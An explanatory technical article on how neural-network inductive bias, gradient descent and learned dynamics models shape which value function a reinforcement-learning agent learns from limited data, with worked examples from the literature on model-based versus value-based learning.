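# How neural-network inductive bias and gradient descent determine which value function is learned from limited data

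## What a value function is, and why limited data leave many candidates

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. Most of its methods rely on a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation. The agent has to learn this function from its own experience, which usually covers only a small part of the situations it could meet, so many functions fit that experience. When a neural network represents the value function, training produces one of these functions. Researchers have used theorems, solvable special cases and experiments on trained networks to find out which one it produces, and why the result can improve when the agent first learns to predict its environment.

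### States, rewards and the Bellman equation

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook describes in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step the agent is in a state, which must include everything about the past that matters for the future. The agent picks an action, receives a reward (a single number) and moves to the next state. The environment's dynamics are the probabilities of each next state and reward, given the current state and action. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy.

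The return is the sum of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value function V gives the expected return from a state under a given policy. The action-value function Q gives the expected return from a state when the agent first takes a particular action and then follows the policy.

*The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) uses a grid with three rows and three columns and the goal in the top left corner. The agent can stand still or move one cell up, down, left or right. Each step brings a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, where the episode ends. The values below leave out the paper's walls and use a discount factor of 0.9. If the policy is to walk straight to the goal, a cell next to the goal has the value −1.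 A cell two steps away has the value −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9, a cell three steps away −2.71, and the far corner about −3.44. If the policy is to stand still forever, every cell except the goal has the value −10, because −10 = −1 + 0.9 × (−10).

Each of these sums is a case of the Bellman equation: the value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state,

V(s) = r + γV(s′),

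with an average over the possibilities where the policy or the environment is random. A similar equation holds for the best possible policy. There the value of an action is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum runs over the next actions a′.

If the Bellman equation for a policy holds at every state, exactly one value function satisfies it. The grid has eight cells with unknown values and eight equations to fix them. Limited data supply only some of the equations. A single step with reward 1 and discount 0.9 gives

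V(s) = 1 + 0.9 V(s′),

which is one equation with two unknowns. Whatever number a learner assigns to V(s′), some V(s) fits.

More data help determine the values of some states more than others. Suppose the data for the grid contain one short walk, from the centre up to the top middle cell and then left to the goal. The episode ends at the goal, so the goal's value is 0, and the two equations from the walk determine the values of the other two cells on the path. The remaining six cells appear in no equation. If the record had stopped one step earlier, its single equation would relate the values of the centre and top middle cells without determining either. Randomness makes the values harder to determine, because each recorded step is then only one sample of the average in the Bellman equation.

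### Three ways of using the same experience

A transition records the state, action, reward and next state of one step. The simplest agent learns from each transition once, as it happens, then discards it. It moves its estimate V(s) part of the way towards the target r + γV(s′). Using the agent's own estimate for the next state in the target is called bootstrapping. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is the version that moves only V(s) and treats the target as fixed. Value spreads slowly with this method. A reward at the end of a maze first changes the value of the last cell before it, and the value of the cell before that changes only on a later visit.

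Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, considered it wasteful to use experience only once, because some experiences are rare and others, such as those that damage the agent, are harmful to repeat. With experience replay, the agent stores its transitions and trains on them repeatedly. Value estimates can then propagate backwards along a recorded path without the agent revisiting it, and they propagate faster if the agent replays the path in reverse.

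A third kind of agent learns a dynamics model, a function that predicts the next state, and often the reward, from a state and an action. The agent applies the model repeatedly to produce a rollout, a sequence of predicted transitions, and trains its value function on the rollout as if it had happened. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) described Dyna, a family of systems that learn alternately from the world and from a learned model of it. A Dyna agent fits its model to the data, and its values to both the data and the model. *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) also adjusted the model to agree with the values. On small random problems, one variant learned values faster than Dyna, a second was ineffective, and a third was harmful.

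An agent can learn from fewer episodes if it uses its data more than once. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* shows this in a maze with 47 states. An agent that learned from each transition once needed about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal performance. An agent that added five updates from a model after every real step needed about five episodes, and one that added fifty needed three.

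The model in this experiment was a table, so these figures are not evidence that models generalise well. For each state and action the agent had already tried, the table stored the reward and next state last seen, and the algorithm looked up only those pairs. The saving therefore came from reusing past experience. Since an action taken in a given state of that maze always has the same result, replaying stored transitions would have supplied the same training examples.

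### Elimination and gradient training

Hypothesis elimination is one way to describe how a learner gets from data to a value function. The learner starts with a stated class of candidate functions, removes every candidate that the data contradict, and returns the set of those that remain.

Some theoretical algorithms do work this way. OLIVE, the algorithm in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016), picks the surviving candidate that predicts the highest value at the start and acts on it. It then removes candidates whose average error in the Bellman equation is large on the states it reaches. A valid candidate has no such error, so OLIVE never removes one.

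An agent with a fixed dataset cannot test its candidate value functions by collecting more data. The method in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore keeps, for each policy, all the functions with a small Bellman error on the data. It uses this set, the "version space", to compute a lower bound on the policy's value at the start state, and selects the policy with the highest lower bound.

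"Small" needs a definition here, because even the true value function will show some error on a finite sample. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes a way to measure the error and set the threshold. For each transition, a candidate f implies a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value that f gives to the next state. The score of f is its error on these targets minus the lowest error that any function in the class achieves on them. The subtraction removes the error due to randomness in the environment, which no function could avoid. The threshold is set just high enough for the true value function to be kept with high probability.

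Each of these algorithms has an explicit rule for using the value functions that remain. OLIVE follows the most optimistic one, and the methods for fixed datasets rely on a pessimistic bound.

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It represents one value function at a time and does not keep a set of all the candidates that fit the data. Its architecture, which training does not change, is the number of units, their arrangement in layers and the connections between them. Initialisation gives the weights their starting values, usually small random numbers, so the network already assigns some value to every possible state before it has seen any data.

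Stochastic gradient descent changes this function in small steps. It takes one example or a small batch, works out how a slight change in each weight would affect the error, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. For TD learning, Sutton and Barto give the rule

w ← w + α [r + γV(s′, w) − V(s, w)] ∇V(s, w).

Here w stands for the weights and α for a small step size. The bracket is the gap between the target and the current estimate. The last term, the gradient, measures how strongly each weight affects the network's output at s. The target also depends on the weights, but TD learning leaves that dependence out of the gradient, while full gradient descent would include it. This is why Sutton and Barto call the rule a semi-gradient method.

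A network generalises because the weights that raise the output at s also affect the output at other states, so one gradient update can change the values of states the agent has never visited. A table can replay bad actions without harm because each entry changes separately, but a network that trains on bad experiences many times in a row may also underestimate other states and actions. Lin's agents therefore replayed only actions that their current policy still had a reasonable chance of choosing.

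Sutton and Barto assume far fewer weights than states, so training must trade accuracy in some states for accuracy in others. Many modern networks are instead overparameterised, meaning that they have enough weights to fit the training data exactly in many different ways. The textbook algorithm accepts any starting weights, and in an overparameterised network this arbitrary choice can still affect the value function after training. The architecture, the update rule and the order of the data can also change the result.

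Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one function to another when both fit the data. Gordon and desJardins, starting from Mitchell's 1980 definition, distinguish representational bias from procedural bias. In a neural network, the architecture is roughly a representational bias and the training procedure a procedural one. Implicit bias is the part of inductive bias that comes from the training procedure without an explicit rule or penalty.

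Gradient training can end at a value function that doesn't fit the data, so it differs from eliminating the candidates that don't fit and then choosing one of the rest. Young and colleagues come close to treating the two as equivalent when they compare two procedures. One keeps the candidates that satisfy the Bellman equation on the data, and the other runs Q-learning, the TD method for the best policy's action values, to convergence on the same data. The comparison assumes that training converges, which is not guaranteed in general with bootstrapped targets and a neural network. Sutton and Barto warn that some methods diverge, with errors that grow without limit. Even when a network fits every transition, it gives a single value for a grid cell the agent never visited, where elimination would leave a range. That value alone doesn't show whether the data or the inductive bias determined it.

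### Lin's question

Lin compared replay with learned models in a simulated world of 25 by 25 cells. An agent that could see only its surroundings had to collect fifteen pieces of food while avoiding four enemies. Replay made learning considerably faster. Agents that learned their own model did consistently worse than agents with replay. When Lin instead gave agents a perfect model, the simulator itself, neither approach was clearly better.

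The learned models were weak. They had no hidden layer, and they often mispredicted enemy positions even after long training, because the enemies moved partly at random. The agents also used the models to look only one step ahead, from states they had visited. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what a good model could do.

Lin's explanation of the result applies more generally. Lin argued that a collection of past transitions is already a model, because it records what followed each action and, through repetition, roughly how often each outcome occurred. The collection also contains everything that a learned model would be trained on. A learned model can generalise from these transitions to predict the result of an action that the agent never tried in that state, and the prediction can serve as extra training data. Lin thought it unclear whether this extra experience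 would do any good, since a value network also generalises and can estimate values for untried actions without first predicting the missing transitions.

Young and colleagues name two cases in which a learned model adds nothing to the stored data. The first is a tabular model of the dynamics. A table does not generalise, so it contains only what is already in the stored transitions. The second is evaluating a fixed policy when the model and the value function are both linear. Fitting the model by least squares and then finding its TD solution gives the same answer as TD learning on the data directly.

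An advantage for the model has to come from structure in the dynamics that the value function cannot exploit equally well. One possible example is the small grid with its walls put back. Predicting where a move leads requires knowing only the agent's cell and whether there is a wall in the cell it is trying to enter. The value of the same move depends on the whole route to the goal, so one wall several cells away can change it. A network that has learned how moves work in some layouts could apply that knowledge in a new one, where the values it learned before may be wrong. Young and colleagues also proved that, for some classes of environment, learning the model first rules out value functions that the Bellman equation alone would not. Their theorem is about which hypotheses can be eliminated, so it does not determine which function a network reaches by gradient descent.

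## What data can rule out, with and without a model of the dynamics

The theorem by Young and colleagues compares two ways of using the same recorded transitions to rule out value functions. The first tests each candidate value function against the Bellman equation on the data. The second discards the dynamics models that disagree with the data, then keeps only the value functions of the remaining models. The second never leaves more candidates than the first, and sometimes leaves far fewer.

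### The two sets

The paper's Theorem 1.1 applies to problems with finitely many states and actions in which every policy eventually reaches a terminal state. Transitions are deterministic, and p(s, a) is the state that follows action a in state s. The learner starts with the reward function r(s, a) and a class H of transition functions that includes p. The return is the undiscounted sum of rewards, and the terminal state has value 0.

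Each transition function p in H has its own optimal action-value function. This is the only function Q that satisfies

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + max Q(p(s, a), a′)

at every state s and action a. The optimal functions for all the members of H form the initial list of candidates, H_Q, and both ways of eliminating start from this list. The dataset D is a collection of transitions (s, a, s′) that at least one member of H could have produced. It needs no rewards, because the learner already has the reward function.

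The Bellman-consistent set H_B(D) contains every Q in H_Q that satisfies

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + max Q(s′, a′) for every transition (s, a, s′) in D.

The model-consistent set H_M(D) contains every Q in H_Q that is the optimal action-value function of some p in H with

p(s, a) = s′ for every transition (s, a, s′) in D.

By the theorem, the model-consistent set always lies inside the Bellman-consistent set. It is strictly smaller for some classes and datasets, and the two sets are equal if H contains every possible transition table.

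The first part follows by substitution. Suppose Q is in the model-consistent set. Then some p in H agrees with all the data, and Q satisfies the Bellman equation for p at every state and action. At a recorded transition, p(s, a) = s′, so the equation becomes Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + max Q(s′, a′). This is the Bellman test, so Q passes it on every recorded transition.

### Two bits and a countdown

A single example from Young and colleagues is enough for the second part. Each state has three components: a countdown that starts at 2, and two bits. In the state (2, 0, 1), for instance, the countdown is at 2, the first bit is 0 and the second is 1. Every action lowers the countdown by one, and any action at countdown 0 ends the episode. That last action earns a reward of 1 if both bits are 1. All other rewards are 0.

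There are three actions, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and the learner doesn't know what they do to the bits. It does know that the dynamics are factored, meaning that each bit's next value depends only on its current value and the action. The rule for one bit therefore has six unknown entries, one for each combination of two values and three actions. The two bits together have twelve entries, each 0 or 1, so H contains 2¹² = 4,096 models.

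The data consist of six transitions. They cover all three actions from (2, 0, 0) and all three from (2, 1, 1).

| State and action | Next state | How to reach the reward from there | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0), action 0 | (1, 1, 0) | action 1 | 1 |
| (2, 1, 1), action 0 | (1, 0, 1) | action 0 | 1 |
| (2, 0, 0), action 1 | (1, 0, 1) | action 0 | 1 |
| (2, 1, 1), action 1 | (1, 1, 0) | action 1 | 1 |
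| (2, 0, 0), action 2 | (1, 0, 0) | impossible | 0 |
| (2, 1, 1), action 2 | (1, 1, 1) | action 2 | 1 |

Each transition determines one entry for each bit. In the first row, action 0 turns the first bit from 0 to 1 and leaves the second at 0. Each row removes three quarters of the remaining models, so their number falls from 4,096 to 1,024, 256, 64, 16, 4 and 1. In the last remaining model, action 0 flips the first bit, action 1 flips the second, and action 2 changes nothing.

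The true values follow from this model. After the first transition the state is (1, 1, 0), and action 1 then flips the second bit, which produces (0, 1, 1) and the reward. The same reasoning gives the value 1 in every row except the fifth, where both bits are 0 with one step left and a single action can flip only one of them. The model-consistent set contains only this value function.

One false candidate is 1 for every action in the state (0, 1, 1) and 0 everywhere else. It assigns the value 0 to all six recorded state-action pairs, so it is wrong about five of them. It still passes the Bellman test on all six, because the equation is 0 = 0 + 0 in each row. The reward is 0, the next state has countdown 1, and the candidate gives every action there the value 0.

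The candidate must also belong to the initial list H_Q, so it must be exactly right for some model in H. It is right for the model in which every action sets both bits to 0, since the reward is then out of reach unless the countdown is already at 0 with both bits at 1. The first transition in the table contradicts that model because the first bit became 1. The false candidate is therefore in the Bellman-consistent set but not in the model-consistent set, which proves the second part.

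The example still works when the learner sees the reward. Young and colleagues add a fourth action that always sets both bits to 1 at a cost of 1, and a recorded episode in which the agent takes this action and then collects the reward. A slightly modified false candidate passes the Bellman test on this episode too. It correctly values the fourth action at −1 + 1 = 0 with one step left, but still gives the value 0 to the five pairs whose true value is 1.

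### Why a full table removes the advantage

To prove the third part, suppose Q passes the Bellman test on all the data. Q is in H_Q, so it is optimal for some transition function p₀, which may contradict the data. Change p₀ so that each recorded state-action pair leads to its recorded next state, and leave every other entry alone. If H contains every possible table, it contains this one. Under the new table, Q satisfies the Bellman equation at the recorded pairs because it passed the test, and at all other pairs because it did so under p₀. Q is therefore optimal for a model in H that agrees with the data, so it is in the model-consistent set.

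The two-bit problem illustrates the construction. Suppose the learner drops the assumption that the bits follow separate rules and keeps only the countdown. A table then has 24 independent entries, one for each combination of countdown, bits and action, and each entry can be any of the four settings of the bits. The six transitions in the data leave 18 entries open, which allows 4¹⁸ tables, or about 69 billion. One of these tables agrees with all six transitions and sends every action at countdown 1 to (0, 0, 0). The candidate that was false before is exactly right for this table, so no further reasoning from the same data could exclude it.

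This construction does not work in the factored class because states share entries, so changing the model at one state changes it at others. The third transition in the table shows action 1 turning the second bit from 0 to 1 at countdown 2. The entry for that transition also determines what action 1 does in the state (1, 1, 0), which the agent never visited.

Taken literally, "every possible table" conflicts with the theorem's assumption that all policies terminate, since some tables send a state back to itself forever. The new table in the proof can also contain a loop that neither source table had. Allowing only tables that respect a countdown, as above, fixes both problems, because changing entries then can't create a loop. Another simple fix is to use a discount factor below 1, which gives the Bellman equation a single solution for any table.

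### Where the information goes

The Bellman test depends on the next state only through the highest value the candidate assigns there. Under the false candidate, this value is 0 for all four states with countdown 1. Any transition from countdown 2 therefore passes the test, whatever it does to the bits, and no number of such transitions can rule out the candidate. Only a transition from countdown 1 to (0, 1, 1) could rule it out. The model-based learner has no such transition either, but it can infer from the rules for the separate bits that one exists.

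*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has a term for this failure to distinguish models. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of functions and policies if they produce the same Bellman updates. With the false candidate, the true model and the model that resets both bits both give an update of 0 at all six recorded pairs. At (1, 1, 0) with action 1, the true model gives 1 and the other gives 0.

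A learner with a model can have the same weakness if it trains the model only on quantities related to value. DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero trains its model this way, to predict rewards, values and good actions but not future observations. Young and colleagues consider it unclear whether such systems get the full benefit of learning a model, because the training signal constrains the model less.

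In the two-bit example, the loss comes from testing one candidate at a time. Any two different states in the six transitions have different values under at least one of the 4,096 models, so an algorithm given a state's values under all the candidates could identify the state and then recover the dynamics. Theorem 1.1 applies only to the one-at-a-time test and leaves open what other methods could do with the same list of value functions.

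*Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) defines an algorithm as model-free if it has access to a state only through the values that all the candidate functions assign to it. The paper proves that for some factored problems, every model-free algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with episode length, while a model-based algorithm needs only polynomially many. The Bellman test on a fixed dataset is model-free by this definition.

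### A much larger gap

The two-bit example shows only that the sets can differ. Young's doctoral thesis, *Leveraging Generic Problem Structure for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024), strengthened the second part of the theorem by proving that the Bellman-consistent set can be larger than the model-consistent set by any factor. The proof adapts an example from Sun and colleagues in which the agent has to enter a passcode.

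The code is a sequence of M moves, each left or right, and the state records the moves so far. After the last move, one more step replaces each correct move in the record with a 1 and each wrong one with a 0. The episode then ends, with a reward of 1 if every digit is 1 and no reward otherwise. The learner knows all of this except the code, so there are 2ᴹ possible models.

Suppose the code has two moves and the agent enters left, right. The record changes to 00, so both moves were wrong and the code must be right, left. One failed episode leaves a single function in the model-consistent set, whatever the code's length.

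The Bellman test removes only one candidate, the value function for the code that the agent tried. The value function for any other code passes at every step. As long as the agent's moves match that other code, the function assigns 1 to each move and 1 to the best action in the next state, so the equation is 1 = 0 + 1. From the first move that doesn't match, both values are 0, and the equation is 0 = 0 + 0. The test therefore leaves 2ᴹ − 1 candidates. For a code of 20 moves, that is 1,048,575 functions, compared with one when the model is available.

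The values lose more information here than in the two-bit problem. After a failed attempt, the records 00, 01 and 10 all have the value 0 under every possible code. A learner that sees only the states' values can't distinguish a code with one wrong move from a code with two, and that difference reveals the answer. Cheikhi and Russo (2024), in *On the Limited Representational Power of Value Functions*, measure such losses by identifying the larger class of models that would have the same value functions.

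Young also proved a version for agents that collect their own data. An agent that picks its actions using only the current state and the Bellman-consistent set can do no better than trying the codes one after another. With 17 moves there are 131,072 codes, and for any strategy such an agent follows, there is a code that gives it a more than 99% chance of earning nothing in its first 1,000 episodes. An agent that uses the model-consistent set can enter any code in the first episode, then earn the full reward in every later one.

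Young acknowledges that the passcode problem is contrived but expects similar situations in practice. For instance, a person could learn the rules of chess from fairly few examples and then work out strong play by imagining different strategies.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires the true transition function to be in the class H. If it isn't, the model-based learner can eliminate the correct value function without any sign of the error. Suppose that in the two-bit problem the actions work as before when the bits are equal, but do nothing when the bits differ. The six recorded transitions stay the same because they all start with equal bits, so the learner still ends with one model and one value function. But the true values of the six pairs are now 0 in the first five rows and 1 in the last. The learner's value function is wrong in four rows, while the false candidate from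 before is wrong in only one.

Requiring a model class to contain the true model is also stronger than requiring a value class to contain the true value function. As Sun and colleagues note of their own result, any class that contains the true model yields a list of value functions that includes the true one, but the reverse need not hold. According to Young's thesis, fitting values directly may be better when the model class is wrong or training fails to find the best model in it, provided there is enough data. The stored transitions then describe the environment more accurately than the learned model does, and the model's errors no longer affect the values.

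The two learners also share the same prior knowledge. The value-based learner starts with exactly those functions that are optimal for some member of H, which is the smallest set that includes every possible true value function. In practice, designers don't list these functions. They choose an architecture for a value network or a model network, and one may suit the problem better than the other. Young and colleagues mention the extreme case where the designer already knows the true value function, so learning a model could only make things worse. Sun and colleagues note a different exception, in which a richer class of value functions can reveal more about the state, so that their lower bound no longer applies. We therefore can't use the theorem to predict which of two particular networks will do better on a particular problem.

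If transitions are deterministic, a single one can refute a candidate value function with certainty. Young and colleagues expect, but don't prove, similar results when transitions are random and data can rule out candidates only with high probability.

Randomness can also make the Bellman test favor a wrong value function over the correct one. Suppose an action earns no reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1. The action's correct value is 0.5, so the correct value function has an error of 0.5 on every sample, or 0.25 when squared. A candidate that assigns 0 to the action and to both next states has no error on these transitions. More data don't help, because the average squared error of the correct function stays at 0.25.

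In ordinary regression, noise in the targets adds the same amount to every candidate's error, so it doesn't affect which candidate has the lowest error. In the Bellman test, the targets include the candidate's own values, so the noise can add a different amount for each candidate and change which one has the lowest error. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* describes a remedy from 1995 that draws two independent next states for each state and action, which usually requires a simulator. The correction described earlier, which subtracts the lowest error in the class, needs no simulator but works only if the class is Bellman complete, meaning that it contains the exact average target of each of its members. Adding a function to the class can break this condition, because the new function's average target may lie outside the class.

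Fitting a dynamics model avoids the problem, because the target is the recorded next state and doesn't depend on the candidate. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) gives guarantees for fixed datasets when the model class contains the true model and the data cover the states and actions of a good policy. Factored dynamics are one of the cases it treats. A model class can also help a value-based learner, because it can be used to construct an approximately Bellman-complete class of value functions that is only moderately larger.

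### From elimination to gradient descent

Young and colleagues state that stochastic gradient descent on a neural network doesn't work by ruling out hypotheses, but they offer an intuition to connect the theorem with networks. Many updates to a large enough network gradually constrain the functions it can represent, and the one it converges to depends on the initial weights and the random choice of batches. Learning a model first may impose more constraints on the value function, which should make training more likely to end at one that generalises well from few data. The paper doesn't prove this conjecture, and the theorem doesn't imply it, because a smaller set of acceptable functions helps only if training would otherwise have ended at one of the functions removed.

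The two-bit problem shows that the number of surviving candidates may be a poor guide to the outcome. A network isn't restricted to the list H_Q, so it can represent a constant function. If it starts with an output of 0 for every state and action, or 1 for every state and action, the Bellman error on all six transitions is 0 and TD learning leaves the weights unchanged. The network that outputs 0 stays wrong for five of the six pairs, while the one that outputs 1 is right for five. The data are the same in both cases, so the initial weights alone determine the result.

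Training on rollouts from the correct model would change both networks. A rollout that ends at (0, 1, 1) has a reward of 1, which contradicts the network with output 0, and a rollout that ends at (0, 0, 0) has no reward, which contradicts the network with output 1. The six recorded transitions don't include these final steps, which supply the errors gradient descent needs to change the values.

However, the model in this argument would have to be a trained network, and all six of its training examples start at countdown 2, so its predictions at countdown 1 depend on how it generalises. A large network can represent nearly any transition table, including the one that sends every state at countdown 1 to (0, 0, 0), and the third part of the theorem gives the model no advantage when the model class is that flexible. The conjecture therefore depends on gradient descent favouring models in which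 each bit follows its own rule. Young and colleagues didn't derive this preference from the theorem, but tested for it in experiments with ordinary networks.

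## When value functions lose information about the dynamics

Value functions can also lose information about the dynamics in more ordinary problems than the passcode problem. Cheikhi and Russo studied several where the value function has a simple form that the learner knows in advance. Estimating values directly was as accurate as fitting a model first in some of them, but far less accurate in others that differed only slightly.

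The task is always to estimate the values of one fixed policy from recorded transitions. Since the policy doesn't change, we can treat its choices as part of the environment. A model then only has to specify where each state leads and what reward follows.

### Different models with the same value functions

Suppose a designer knows that the true model belongs to a certain class. Each model in the class has a value function. A value-based learner, as Cheikhi and Russo define it, receives the set of these value functions and the data, and returns one of the functions. Going from models to value functions loses information if a strictly larger class of models has exactly the same set of value functions, because nothing in the learner's input then shows that the true model belongs to the smaller class.

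Their main example is a decoupled system, in which the state's components evolve independently and the reward is a sum of one term per component. The value function is then also a sum of one function per component. Cheikhi and Russo call such functions separable, and every separable function is the value function of some decoupled system.

Separable functions nevertheless fit systems that are not decoupled at all. Take any separable function V and any transition probabilities, and give each state the reward

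r(s) = V(s) − γ × (the average of V over the next states).

Moving the last term to the other side gives the Bellman equation, so V is the correct value function for those transitions and rewards.

For example, let the state be two switches, each at 0 or 1, and let V be the number of switches at 1. At every step, both switches move to the opposite of the first switch's old position. With a discount factor of 0.9, the state (0, 0) leads to (1, 1), so its reward is 0 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.8. The same calculation gives rewards of −0.8 for (0, 1), 1 for (1, 0) and 2 for (1, 1). The value function and the rewards are both separable, even though the transitions are coupled because the second switch's next position depends entirely on the first switch.

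The larger class can have far more free parameters. Four independent components with five states each have 80 free transition probabilities in total. If the joint next state can depend on the joint current state in any way, there are 390,000.

### What the loss costs

Cheikhi and Russo compared a model-based value estimate with least-squares temporal-difference learning (LSTD), which solves directly for the weights at which the TD updates average to zero over the dataset. They generated random decoupled systems with five states per component and recorded 1,000 steps from each, with a discount factor of 0.9. The ratio of LSTD's squared error to that of the model-based estimate, averaged over 80 records, grew rapidly as they added components. It did so whether they measured error over all possible states or only over the states in the record.

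Linear systems make the reason easier to see. Let the state be a single number x, which moves to roughly ax at the next step and brings a reward of roughly θx. Its value is βx for some weight β. LSTD computes

β = Σ xr / Σ x(x − γx′),

with sums over the recorded transitions. A model-based learner fits a = Σ xx′ / Σ x² and θ = Σ xr / Σ x² by least squares, then computes the value weight of the fitted model, β = θ / (1 − γa). Substituting a and θ into this formula gives LSTD's answer exactly. The same cancellation works with d numbers in the state and a full d × d matrix in place of a, which is why a learned model adds nothing in the linear case that Young and colleagues describe.

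Suppose the designer knows that the d numbers evolve independently. The model then has only d coefficients to fit instead of d². The possible value functions are still all linear functions of the state, so this knowledge doesn't change the LSTD estimate. In effect, LSTD still fits all d² coefficients, including those for nonexistent influences between components.

Cheikhi and Russo derived the resulting error for a system in which every component shrinks by the same factor at each step and contributes equally to the reward. With plenty of data, the ratio of the two errors grows in proportion to the number of components. When the shrinkage and discount factors are both 0.9, their formulas give a ratio of about 9.6 for ten components. They also simulated this system with 1,000 transitions and 100 repetitions, and the results agreed with the theory.

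In the linear-quadratic case, the state again moves linearly, but the reward is a quadratic function of it, as when the penalty is the squared distance from a target. The value function is then also quadratic, so it is linear in the products of pairs of state components. The expected products at the next step are linear in the current ones. A state of n numbers has n² products, so a general linear rule for predicting the next products has n⁴ coefficients. The true rule has only n² free parameters, because each coefficient is a product of two entries of the original n × n matrix. LSTD is equivalent to fitting all n⁴ coefficients separately, which for a state of ten numbers means 10,000 coefficients instead of 100.

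| What the designer knows about the model | Its value functions | All models with those value functions | Is LSTD less accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a full table) | All functions | The same class | No |
| Independent components, additive rewards | Separable functions | Arbitrary transitions | Yes |
| Independent linear components, linear rewards | Linear functions | All linear dynamics | Yes |
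| Linear dynamics, linear rewards | Linear functions | Essentially the same class | No |
| Linear dynamics, quadratic rewards | Quadratic functions | A class with order n⁴ parameters instead of n² | Yes |

LSTD is less accurate than model-based methods in exactly the three cases where the larger class exists. This counts against Recht's earlier conjecture that model-based methods do better because they learn from the whole next state, while LSTD compresses it into one number, the reward plus the next value. LSTD compresses the next state just as much when the dynamics and rewards are both linear, but it is no less accurate in that case.

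According to *Sample-Optimal Parametric Q-Learning Using Linearly Additive Features* (2019), Parr and colleagues (2008) showed that a particular solution for linear values is equivalent to one from a linear transition model. If the transition probabilities are linear in a set of features, then the action values of every policy are linear in those features and the reward. But the action values can also be linear when the transitions are not, and the Bellman error can then be arbitrarily large.

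Five deliberately simple cases can't establish a general rule. Cheikhi and Russo proved only for the linear systems that LSTD amounts to fitting an overly large model class, and they suggest the same explanation for the decoupled tables. They also note that a designer who knows about the decoupling could build it into a value-based algorithm. In all three cases with a gap, the designer builds the structure into the model-based learner, whereas a neural network would have to find it through inductive bias.

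### When the learner can't see the state

The exponential gap that Sun and colleagues proved has a different source. Their model-free learner sees only the values that the candidate functions assign to a state, whereas Cheikhi and Russo's value-based learner sees the full state and lacks only knowledge of how the dynamics are structured. Sun and colleagues' restriction would have no effect in the five cases above, because the state can be worked out from its values under enough candidate functions.

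In their proof, Sun and colleagues construct a second version of the passcode problem in which every wrong code leads to the same failure state. Every failed attempt has the value 0 under all the candidates, so a learner restricted to seeing values can't tell the two versions apart. In the second version, a failure reveals only that one code is wrong, so the learner has to try the codes one after another. If it makes few attempts relative to the number of codes, then for at least one choice of the correct code it has at least a one-in-three chance of ending with a policy that falls short of the best by more than half the maximum reward.

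This lower bound also applies to methods that search over policies without estimating values. Unlike Cheikhi and Russo's learner, the agent must explore, so some of the difficulty comes from finding the reward.

### Value functions that are harder to represent

A separate argument for models is that the value function may be too complicated for the network to represent. In *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Dong, Luo and Ma constructed an example in which the state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Action 0 doubles the number and drops the integer part, which shifts the digits one place to the left. Action 1 does the same and then adds 2⁻ᴴ, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter. This addition flips the H-th digit and may carry into earlier ones. The reward is 1 if the first digit is 1, with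 a small penalty for action 1.

A good agent checks digit H + 1, which is about to move into place H, and chooses action 1 if that digit is 0, so that a 1 reaches the front H − 1 steps later. The dynamics for each action consist of at most three straight lines, but the best policy switches back and forth as the state increases and has 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces, or 2,048 for a discount factor of 0.9. The optimal value function is a fractal. Dong and colleagues proved that a piecewise linear value function needs exponentially many pieces in H for its policy to earn 92% of the best possible reward. A fixed-depth network of standard piecewise linear units would therefore need exponentially many units.

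Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a stronger separation. In one of their problems, the state contains a logical formula and a setting of its variables, and the agent can change the variables one at a time. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the final setting satisfies the formula, or 0.5 if it gives up at the start. Checking a setting and changing a variable are simple, so a small circuit of constant depth can compute the model. The optimal value at the start is 1 if some setting satisfies the formula and 0.5 otherwise, so computing it solves 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem. Under widely held conjectures in complexity theory, no network with a constant number of layers and polynomial width can represent the optimal value function.

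In another problem, the agent evaluates the gates of a logical circuit and earns a reward if the circuit's output is 1. A good policy is easy to represent because it only has to pick a gate whose inputs are ready, but the value function is hard to represent because it depends on the result of the whole computation.

These results concern what a network can represent even with unlimited data. In Cheikhi and Russo's work, the value functions are all simple and the learner knows their form, so complexity can't explain the gap. Dong and colleagues point out that the value function can also be simple when the model is complicated, because part of the state may follow very complicated dynamics that don't affect the reward.

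Complexity also can't explain why training a value network on model rollouts would improve it, because the network still couldn't represent the function. Dong and colleagues found that algorithms that train a policy or value network on model rollouts fell short on their problems, as model-free algorithms did. Planning with the model when choosing an action avoids this difficulty, because the agent computes the values it needs instead of storing them in a network.

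### Models trained only to predict values

When a model is trained on values, how much information it loses about the dynamics depends on how many functions and policies it has to match. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* calculates how quickly adding functions and policies shrinks the set of value-equivalent models, those with the same Bellman updates as the true model. If the rewards are known, a function v gives one equation for each state and action, which fixes the average of v over the next state. In a problem with 68 states, the next-state distribution for each state-action pair has 67 free probabilities, so one function leaves most of them undetermined. A function that is a linear combination of earlier ones adds no information. With enough independent functions and policies, only the true model remains.

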